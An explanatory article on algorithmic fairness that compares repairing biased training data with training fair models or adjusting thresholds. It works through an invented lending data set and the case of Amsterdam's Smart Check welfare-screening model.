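# Debiasing training data or training fair models on biased data: trade-offs and evidence

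## What biased data means and where bias can be corrected

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a visit from an investigator. These models learn from past cases, each of which pairs a person's features, such as income or years in a job, with a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "repaid". If the past cases are biased against a group, the model will often reproduce that bias. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how to detect and address it.

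A lender's records may show one group of borrowers repaying less often than another, and a model fitted to those records will tend to approve fewer people from that group. The lender could alter the records before training, for instance by giving extra weight to the group's repaid loans. Or it could leave the records unchanged and put a fairness requirement on the model or on the final decisions. The better choice depends on why the records show a gap. The phrase "biased data" is little help in identifying the reason, because people use it for at least four different conditions.

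### Four conditions with one name

Labels may be wrong more often for one group than for another, which researchers call label bias. A model of reoffending usually learns from arrests, since nobody has a record of undetected crime. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a case in which two groups reoffend equally often, but police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. The records then show a difference that does not exist, and a model trained on them would probably learn to discriminate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the lack of an arrest is weak evidence that someone committed no crime.

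Labels can also be correct but selective, because they exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker picked out. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, every fraud case on file could be genuine and the file would still exaggerate foreigners' share of fraud, because Dutch offenders who were not reported would be missing from it. Favier and colleagues find this difference in reporting plausible but do not establish it.

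Other people barely appear in the data. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau records to census and tax data for over 25 million Americans. They found that about 91% of the population has a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race. Few people are therefore missing entirely, but some have files with few entries. The paper points to earlier research in which minority borrowers with solid repayment histories were grouped with riskier peers because their files were so thin. The entries in such files may be accurate, but there are too few of them to distinguish these borrowers.

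Sometimes the records are accurate. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73% of Black Americans had fallen 90 days or more behind on some obligation in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White Americans. Differences in income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of this gap and of the similar gaps between social classes and between hometowns. Childhood seems to matter a good deal. By comparing people whose families moved when they were at different ages, they attribute at least half of the variation between hometowns to growing up there. A gap with causes like these may be deeply unjust, but it is not an error in the data, and a lender who treats it as one will predict badly.

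### Does repairing the data falsify it?

The main argument against data repair is that it detaches the model from reality. An early version of this argument concerned word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. Embeddings learned from ordinary text put female names nearer to family words and male names nearer to career words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) proposed editing the embeddings to remove gender associations from words that should be neutral. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) reports the criticism that this changes the AI's model of the world instead of correcting how the AI acts on it. Bryson (2016), who with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan had found human-like biases in standard language tools, wrote in a blog post that children could likewise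 pick up bias just by learning to talk, but that adults can also tell them explicitly to treat every person as equally important.

The same argument applies to lending. Suppose a lender's records show that 80 of every 100 borrowers in group A repaid their loans, compared with 60 of every 100 in group B. The lender relabels 20 of every 40 defaulters in group B as repayers, and the model now predicts 80% repayment for both groups. If the original records were accurate, the prediction for group B is too high. The lender will make loans that end in default, and the defaults will stay on the borrowers' credit files for years.

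The objection that debiasing makes a model lose touch with reality is serious, but it applies fully only where the records accurately describe an unequal society. If 20 of group B's 40 defaults were clerical errors, a model trained on the uncorrected file would misrepresent reality. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that true, unbiased labels exist, that the data show a distorted version of them, and that suitable reweighting can recover the originals. Correction can similarly make data more accurate when labels are selective or people are missing, as when a pollster reweights an unrepresentative sample.

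Correcting bias can go wrong even when the bias is correctly identified. Favier and colleagues point out that equalising the groups' rates of favourable labels undoes label bias only if the labels of the right individuals change; otherwise the data may end up further from the truth than before. The correction must also suit the type of bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that a constraint that can undo under-representation may fail when the labels are wrong.

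Even when the records are accurate, the objection rules out only falsifying the lender's estimates, not acting on them in a way that narrows the gap. A lender can accept the lower forecast for group B and still choose to approve more of the group's members, as an open policy whose cost it can measure. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* considers the view that one should debias society rather than word embeddings, and responds that machine learning should at least not amplify society's biases.

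### What the records measure and what the lender wants to know

Which condition holds therefore matters a great deal, and the lender usually cannot tell from the records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why by separating the "construct space", the qualities on which one would like to base a decision, from the "observed space", the measurements one has. A college might want to admit students with grit but have only a survey-based grit score. It might want to know applicants' verbal ability but have only their SAT results, and some research suggests that the verbal questions function differently for African-American students.

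For the lender, the construct is how likely an applicant is to repay *this* loan. The observed space is a credit file. According to Bakker and colleagues, the most common delinquencies in credit files are unpaid phone, TV, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills. Mortgages, credit cards and car loans make up a much smaller share. So even an accurate record of missed payments might be a poor measure of how likely an applicant is to repay a mortgage.

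Since nobody observes the construct space, anyone who designs a fair procedure has to make an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely track the real qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, so any sizeable gap in the data comes from the measurement. They also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ for reasons outside people's control but the decision should treat them as if they did not. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the justification differs. Evidence about repayment could refute the factual claim, while the moral one is a policy that no data set can confirm or refute.

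Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups really are alike, equalising their decisions prevents discrimination however badly the measurements distort things. But if the groups differ somewhat and biased measurement exaggerates the difference, equalising the decisions discriminates against the better-performing group, whose members receive worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. Taking the measurements at face value discriminates against the lower-performing group. This mixed case is probably common. Favier and colleagues show that each combination of an assumed bias and an assumed fair world implies properties that the biased data must have, so checking a data set for those properties can at least rule out some assumptions.

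### Three places to intervene

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual division of methods into those applied before, during and after training. It summarises a 2024 review that counted 123 publications on changing the data, 212 on changing the training and 56 on changing the outputs.

Data repair happens before training. It requires access to the training data and, typically, to the group membership of the people in it, but the finished model can score a new applicant without knowing the applicant's group. Fairness-aware training adds a fairness requirement to the training objective. It also typically uses group membership in the training data, and it requires control of the training process, so a lender that buys its scores from someone else cannot use it. Threshold adjustment leaves the trained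 model alone and changes each group's cut-off score for approval. It works on any model, including one whose inner workings are secret, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when deciding, and the law may forbid using that information.

Deleting the group column does not remove bias, because other features act as proxies for group membership, as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. American credit-scoring algorithms cannot use race, income, location or age, yet Bakker and colleagues report that in 2020 the average score on VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score, was 719 for White and 621 for Black individuals.

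Even checking for bias requires good information about groups. In 2022, VantageScore's developer argued that its score showed no racial bias, using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race. Bakker and colleagues replicated that result, then looked at individuals' actual race. Among people aged 35–42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black individuals became delinquent in the next four years, compared with 47% of White individuals. The earlier analysis missed this mainly because it used ZIP codes. Small groups are also hard to audit because estimates for them are noisy. Ferrara warns that an audit with a fixed pass mark will raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

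### Measuring a fair decision

Most fairness measures come from counting right and wrong decisions. Here is an invented lender with 100 applicants in each group.

| Outcome and decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 60 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 20 | 15 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 5 | 10 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 15 | 30 |

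The base rate, the share who would repay, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves. It is 75% in both groups (60 of 80 in A and 45 of 60 in B). Equal true positive rates are called *equal opportunity*. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. It is 25% in both groups (5 of 20 in A and 10 of 40 in B). The lender's decisions therefore also satisfy *equalized odds*, which requires both rates to be equal across groups.

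They fail other tests. The lender approves 65% of group A and 55% of group B, which violates *demographic parity*, the requirement of equal approval rates. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay, is 92% in group A (60 of 65) and 82% in group B (45 of 55), which violates *predictive parity*, the requirement of equal PPVs. A related measure, *calibration*, applies to scores before anyone sets a cut-off. For example, of the applicants given a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% in each group should repay.

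A real lender could not fill in this table, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Of the three rates, it can compute only the PPV directly. The other two require a guess about the refused applicants, which is again the problem of selective labels.

### Why an imperfect model cannot equalise everything

Call the base rate p and take N applicants. Then pN of them would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pN of those. For each approved applicant who repays, there are (1−PPV)/PPV approved applicants who default. Multiplying gives the number of bad loans, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

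FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova uses this identity to show that two groups with different base rates cannot generally have the same PPV, TPR and false positive rate. In the table, p/(1−p) is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, so if the two groups had the same PPV and TPR, group A's false positive rate would have to be 4/1.5, or about 2.7 times, group B's. If the lender raises group B's PPV to 92% and keeps its TPR at 75%, group B's false positive rate must fall from 25% to about 9%, while group A's stays at 25%. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal, the lender approves no defaulters, or it approves nobody who would repay.

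Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are computed, so it also applies to scores assigned by a human loan officer.

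Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Here the "positive" prediction is unwelcome because it is a high-risk rating. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that the ratings satisfied predictive parity. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so predictive parity made unequal error rates unavoidable. Matching the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal PPVs may be preferable, at least in some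 cases, and notes that using different cut-offs for each group would achieve this.

The *p* in all these calculations is a *recorded* base rate. Chouldechova warns that if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the fairness comparisons may mislead. Wrong labels could create a conflict between fairness measures, which correcting the labels would reduce or remove. Where the records are accurate, relabelling will not help. Credit scores illustrate this problem. At a given score, Black borrowers default more often than White borrowers, which suggests that their scores are too high. Yet the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* reports that Black and Hispanic consumers with spotless repayment records before and after scoring get lower scores than White consumers with similar records, which suggests that their scores are too low. Raising or lowering the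 scores would reduce one problem and worsen the other. The 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* concludes that fixing both requires narrowing the differences in delinquency.

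## One set of loan records, handled four ways

A small invented data set lets the reader follow each correction by hand. A lender has records of 800 past loans, 400 to group A and 400 to group B. Each record gives the borrower's group, a credit band (high or low) and whether the borrower repaid. In both groups, 75% of high-band borrowers and 25% of low-band borrowers repaid. The groups differ only in how many borrowers are in each band.

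| Group and band | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| A, high band | 225 | 75 |
| A, low band | 25 | 75 |
| B, high band | 75 | 25 |
| B, low band | 75 | 225 |

So 250 of A's 400 borrowers repaid, compared with 150 of B's. A model trained on these records in the ordinary way will predict a 75% chance of repayment for anyone in the high band and 25% for anyone in the low band, whatever their group. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose predicted chance is at least 50%, and the next 800 applicants are like the last 800. The lender will approve the high band and refuse the low band. It will get 200 decisions wrong, making 100 loans that default and refusing 100 people who would have repaid. Its true positive rate (TPR) will be 90% in group A (225 of 250) and 50% in group B (75 of 150).

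### Reweighting

The mildest form of data repair leaves every record as it is and changes only how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each record's weight is the number of records that would share its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do. Half of the lender's borrowers are in group A and half of all borrowers repaid, so if group and repayment were unrelated, a quarter of the records, or 200, would belong to A borrowers who repaid. There are 250 of them, so each gets a weight of 200/250 = 0.8. The 250 B borrowers who defaulted get the same weight. The 150 A borrowers who defaulted and the 150 B borrowers who repaid each get a weight of 200/150, or about 1.33.

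Each group now has the equivalent of 200 repayments and 200 defaults, so the gap in the training data is gone. When training software cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders instead duplicate some records and drop others until each combination has the right number. Reweighting is easy to apply, and IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, AIF360, includes it.

In A's high band, the 225 repayments now count as 180 and the 75 defaults as 100, so a model that uses group membership predicts a 64% chance of repayment. It predicts 83% for B's high band, although both bands actually repaid at 75%. Its predictions for the low bands move from 25% to 17% in A and 36% in B. None of these changes crosses 50%, so the lender approves and refuses the same people as before. A model that does not use group membership would predict 70% for the high band and 30% for the low band, which would also leave every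 decision unchanged.

The same weights could matter a great deal with another cut-off. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan might require a 70% chance of repayment. It would approve both high bands under the original model, but under the reweighted model it would approve B's high band and refuse all 300 people in A's, who are just as likely to repay. A realistic model uses many features, so some applicants will be close to any cut-off and reweighting will change the decisions about them. But the formula for the weights does not include the cut-off. Kamiran and Calders reasoned, plausibly, that a model trained on balanced data would probably make more balanced decisions. However, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reports tests in which reweighting often left "substantial disparity".

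One could instead search for weights that do change the decisions. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) do this with a genetic algorithm in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They start from random sets of weights, train a model with each set, score the models for accuracy and fairness, and recombine and mutate the best sets over many generations. They find that how much this helps depends on the fairness measure.

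No set of weights would equalise this lender's approval rates unless it led the lender to approve or refuse everyone. The weighted repayment rate in B's low band exceeds 50% only if a B repayment counts more than three times as much as a B default. All 300 people in the band are then approved together, which raises B's approval rate from 25% to 100%.

### Changing labels and editing features

A more intrusive repair changes the recorded outcomes. Kamiran and Calders call it "massaging". They relabel some defaulters in the worse-off group as repayers and the same number of repayers in the better-off group as defaulters, which keeps the total number of repayments fixed. They have in mind cases such as a bank that can make only so many loans. The number of changes needed in each group is

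M = gap × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total size)

The repayment gap is 25 percentage points, so M = 0.25 × 400 × 400 / 800 = 50. After 50 changes in each direction, each group has 200 repayments and 200 defaults.

To limit the loss of accuracy, Kamiran and Calders relabel borderline cases. They train a model on the original records, rank everyone by predicted repayment, and relabel the B defaulters with the highest predictions and the A repayers with the lowest. In the lender's file, this means relabelling all 25 defaulters in B's high band and then 25 defaulters in its low band. In group A, all 25 repayers in the low band are relabelled, and then 25 repayers in the high band.

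| Group and band | Repaid, in the original records | Predicted after reweighting | "Repaid" after label changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high band | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| A, low band | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| B, high band | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| B, low band | 25% | 36% | 33% |

A model trained on the relabelled file will predict that everyone in B's high band repays and nobody in A's low band does. It will still approve the two high bands and refuse the two low ones, so changing an eighth of the records has made the lender's predictions worse without changing any decisions.

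Feature editing changes the inputs and leaves the labels alone. In *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) classify a 2015 method by Feldman and colleagues as a form of data repair. The method changes each feature so that its distribution is the same in both groups, while keeping people in the same order within their group. Someone at the 60th percentile of income in group B would get the same edited income as someone at the 60th percentile in group A.

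The lender could apply this to the credit band by moving 100 of A's high-band borrowers to the low band and 100 of B's low-band borrowers to the high band. It would have to pick them at random because the file does not rank people within a band. Half of each group would then be in the high band. This edit does change decisions. If the lender edits new applicants' bands the same way, it approves 50% of each group, and its errors rise from 200 to 300. It must also know each applicant's group to edit the band, which most data repair does not require.

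### Fairness-aware training with the reductions method

In a study of 204 software projects on GitHub that used fairness tools, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, found that fairness-aware training was the most common way of reducing bias. If the lender wants equal opportunity, it looks for the model h that solves this problem:

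minimise error(h), subject to TPR_A(h) − TPR_B(h) ≤ ε and TPR_B(h) − TPR_A(h) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap the lender will accept. The standard way to handle such a problem is to turn each constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price, called a Lagrange multiplier. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ₁ [TPR_A(h) − TPR_B(h) − ε] + λ₂ [TPR_B(h) − TPR_A(h) − ε]

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. One player picks a model to make L small, and the other picks non-negative weights on the constraints to make L large, raising the weight on whichever constraint the model violates. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the model has the lowest error that the constraints allow.

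Their main contribution is to show that the first player's move is an ordinary training run with weighted examples. They call this a "reductions" approach because it reduces fair classification to a problem that existing software can solve. With the fairness penalties fixed, approving or refusing each training example adds a set amount to the training loss. In the lender's case, refusing a repayer adds 1, as does approving a defaulter. If A's true positive rate is too high, approving an A repayer adds δ, and approving a B repayer subtracts (5/3)δ. The B amount is larger because B has fewer repayers (150 against 250), so each one changes the group's rate by more. An A repayer therefore counts as 1 − δ examples and a B repayer as 1 + (5/3)δ.

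The algorithm then repeatedly trains a model using the current weights, measures the gap in true positive rates, and adjusts the penalties. It stops when the average of all the models so far and the average of the penalties are together close enough to equilibrium.

In the early rounds on the lender's data, the model approves both high bands. The gap is 40 points, so δ rises. When δ reaches 2/3, each A repayer counts as a third of an example. The 225 repayers in A's high band then weigh the same as its 75 defaulters, and with any further increase the model refuses the whole band. At that δ, the model still refuses B's low band, because its 75 repayers count as about 158, against 225 defaulters. The model would start to approve that band only at δ = 1.2. But once the model refuses everyone in A, the gap reverses and δ falls, so the rounds alternate between approving and refusing A's high band.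 In the average model, an applicant in that band has about a 56% chance of approval, and both true positive rates are 50%. The lender now makes about 267 errors and has approved nobody new in group B.

The final model is therefore randomized, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of penalties for unfairness and keeps a single, deterministic model, but that model may miss the fairness target. On the lender's data, no penalty produces a model with a gap below 40 points.

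The method works with any type of model that accepts weighted examples, and it covers many definitions of fairness, though not calibration or predictive parity. Its accuracy guarantee improves with the size of the data set, but its fairness guarantee depends on the number of relevant records in each group. For equal opportunity in group B, the relevant records are the 150 repayers.

Agarwal and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input. In this example, a lender that did not use group membership could equalise the two true positive rates only by approving the same share of each credit band. It would then be ignoring the credit band and getting half of its decisions wrong.

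### Training against an adversary

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, and Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, add the fairness requirement to each adjustment. They train two models together: a predictor that estimates the outcome, and an adversary that predicts the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can do no better with the output than without it, the output carries no information about the group, and demographic parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with the favourable label.

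Among the lender's repayers, an adversary that guesses group A for everyone approved and group B for everyone refused is right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if it always guesses A. The predictor has to change until its decisions no longer help the adversary guess a repayer's group.

If L_P is the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's, the predictor moves its weights in the direction opposite to

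∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of that step that lies along the adversary's gradient, which could otherwise help the adversary. The third makes the adversary worse, and α sets how strongly.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data in which a feature, u, averages one point higher in group 1 than in group 0. An ordinary model predicts the outcome from 0.7u + 0.7r, where r is the group (0 or 1). Deleting r would not remove the group difference, because u also differs between the groups. With the adversary, the model learns roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels group 1's average advantage, in effect setting a higher cut-off for that group.

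The theoretical guarantee requires both models to converge, under assumptions that Zhang and colleagues say neural networks usually do not meet. In practice, they found the method "hard to get right and often touchy". When they first tried to achieve equalized odds, they often ended up closer to demographic parity, and they had to increase α gradually during training to fix this. The reductions method is slower because it retrains the model many times, but it is easier to tell when it has worked.

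### Separate cut-offs for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, and a way to achieve them by adjusting thresholds. The procedure needs only the model's output and each person's group, plus past outcomes to set the rule. For a model with two possible outputs and two groups, the rule is four approval probabilities, one for each combination of output and group. Standard software can find the best four exactly by solving a small linear programme.

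With a finely graded score, the lender could equalise true positive rates by moving one group's cut-off. With only two bands, it again has to use a lottery within a band. It can raise B's rate to 90% by approving 80% of B's low band, which adds 240 loans. Of these, 60 are repaid and 180 default, so errors rise by 120. Or it can lower A's rate to 50% by refusing about 133 people in A's high band. Of these, 100 would have repaid and 33 would have defaulted, so errors rise by about 67.

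Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and achieving it with the least loss changes decisions in both groups. The lender refuses 29% of A's high band and approves 29% of B's low band.

| Decision rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | TPR, A | TPR, B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bands only | 75% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 200 |
| Equal opportunity, raising B | 75% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 320 |
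| Equal opportunity, lowering A | 42% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 267 |
| Equalized odds | 54% | 46% | 64% | 64% | 286 |
| Demographic parity at 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 300 |

Better prediction would reduce most of these losses in accuracy. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds with no errors. Demographic parity would still force it to make 100 errors, because 250 people in A would repay and only 150 in B. More generally, Kamiran and Calders prove that when the two groups are the same size, a perfect predictor loses half a point of accuracy for each point it removes from the gap in approval rates. Hardt and colleagues see this difference as an argument for their measures, because a lender that bears the losses from its poor predictions about group B has a reason to collect better information about that group.

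Kamiran and Calders object to any use of group membership in decisions. They call it contradictory to use a sensitive attribute to ensure that decisions do not depend on it, and warn that doing so may expose the decision-maker to legal claims. The objection applies equally to a fairness-trained model that takes group membership as an input. The negative weight in Zhang and colleagues' example has the same effect as a separate cut-off, but is harder to see.

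### Levelling down

Lowering A's rate adds fewer errors than raising B's, so an algorithm set to equalise the rates with as few errors as possible will lower A's. The reductions method did this, and threshold adjustment will do the same. Each refusal in A's high band adds half an error on average, as does each approval in B's low band. But a refusal in A's high band closes more of the gap, because it is more likely to affect someone who would have repaid, so closing the gap takes 133 refusals or 240 approvals.

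Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down", a term they reserve for cases in which the better-off group's loss is not needed for anyone else's gain. Refusing 133 people in A while approving nobody new in B fits that definition. If the lender had money for only 400 loans, moving some of them from A to B would instead be redistribution. The three argue that levelling down happens because a fairness measure such as equal opportunity requires two numbers to match without specifying what they should be, so the demand for accuracy determines their values.

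This happens with real data too. Zhang and colleagues tested their adversarial method on US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year and aiming for equalized odds. Before the correction, the model identified 2,062 of 3,256 high-earning men and 325 of 590 high-earning women. Afterwards it identified 1,840 of the men and 327 of the women. The gap in true positive rates shrank from about eight percentage points to one, almost entirely because the model missed more men. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, so someone who saw just the accuracy and the remaining gap would have thought the correction was a success.

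Mittelstadt and colleagues found a milder pattern when they ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. The Fairlearn code uses the reductions method and the AIF360 code uses reweighting. In both, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. They point out that fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell who lost.

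Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group's rate to reach some floor. Lowering A's rate does not help B reach the floor. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 70% in each group, it approves 40% of B's low band and leaves A's approvals unchanged. It makes 260 errors, slightly fewer than under levelling down, and B's repayers are better off. A gap of 20 points remains. With a floor of 90%, the gap disappears, but the lender makes the full 320 errors.

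This is a good argument against levelling down, but it does not show that the lender should level up. Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is cancer screening, where the extra false positives mean unnecessary scans and each missed case may be fatal. It is hard to see why anyone would lower one group's detection rate there to match another's. A loan the borrower cannot repay can do more harm than an unnecessary scan. If the records are right, three-quarters of the extra borrowers in B's low band will default, and they will bear much of the cost.

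Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified, for instance as temporary pressure. Benton County, Oregon, for example, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A lender whose software levels down by default has not chosen to do so for any such reason.

### If 100 of the defaults never happened

All of these error counts depend on the records being accurate. Suppose instead that 100 of the 225 borrowers recorded as defaulting in B's low band actually repaid in full. Then 175 of the 300 people in the band repaid, or 58%, and group B has 250 repayers in all, the same number as group A.

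The same decisions now have different results. Approving 80% of B's low band still means 240 loans, but 140 are repaid and 100 default, so a change that seemed to add 120 errors removes 40. Approving the whole band would remove 50. Levelling down still adds about 67 errors, and it does not equalise the true positive rates. A's rate falls to 50%, while B's is 30% (75 of 250), not the 50% the lender believes.

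The data repairs do better in this case, but not by much. Reweighting raises the prediction for B's low band from 25% to 36%, which is closer to the true 58% but still below the cut-off. Label changing alters 100 labels, but only 25 of them are in B's low band, where all the mistakes are, so at most 25 of the changes can be right. If the lender picks those 25 at random from the band's recorded defaulters, it will correct about 11 mistakes, and the other 89 or so changes will turn accurate records into false ones.

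Kamiran and Calders judged their methods by accuracy on the recorded labels, but conceded that this is debatable if a biased process produced the labels. They argued that any alternative would mean assuming which people had been mislabelled, and would favour whichever method shared that assumption. Hardt and colleagues proved a related result, that two situations can call for different ideas of fairness and still produce identical statistics on groups, predictions and outcomes, so no test based on those statistics can tell them apart.

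The lender is in the same position, because its file contains the same 800 rows whether or not the 100 defaults are real. To find out, it needs information from outside the file. It could check a random sample of 50 of the 225 recorded defaults in B's low band against the borrowers' bank statements. If the records are accurate, it will find no mistakes, and if 100 are wrong, it should find about 22.

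## Amsterdam's reweighted model for checking welfare applications

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. Its training labels were judgements by the city's own staff, and the city had no outside record to check them against. The first version was biased against people without Dutch nationality. The city reweighted the training data, and the new model looked much fairer in tests. In live use, however, it was biased against Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned it.

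Most of the evidence comes from an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, described in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city handed over its code and documents, but European data protection law barred it from sharing individual records. Lighthouse therefore designed tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only totals. The city could have sent back wrong numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign that it did, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

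### What the model learned from

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Lighthouse reported with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

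The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that learns how much each feature raises or lowers the risk score and adds up the contributions, so staff can see why an applicant scored high. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

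The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled "investigation-worthy" or not. It admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the labels could be biased against foreigners.

The labels also covered only people whom staff had already decided to investigate. Staff labeled more than half of the training cases investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The label may not have meant that the applicant had done something wrong, because most investigations of applications find nothing. However, those investigations and the training data may cover different sets of cases.

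### Which errors to equalise

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model flags wrongly. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally. It also considered the *false discovery rate*, the percentage of flagged people whom the model flags wrongly, but thought this measure had more to do with the efficiency of the predictions than with their effect on vulnerable groups.

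Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those needing no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

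The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that staff judged not to need investigation. This share was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so the recorded base rates for needing investigation were 47% and 60%. Rates this high suggest that the figures describe people whom caseworkers had already singled out rather than ordinary applicants. Chouldechova's identity implies that no imperfect model could have equalised all the measures with base rates this far apart.

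One weakness of the city's measure is that it can be equal for both groups even when non-Dutch applicants who need no investigation are more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. With these base rates, a model that wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

Like the lender's error counts, the audit's measures of wrong flags depend on accurate labels. If staff wrongly labeled some applications from non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the model's flags on them would count as correct.

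### The first model and the caseworkers

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

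The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first model's pattern. Lighthouse concluded that the first model was more biased overall against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

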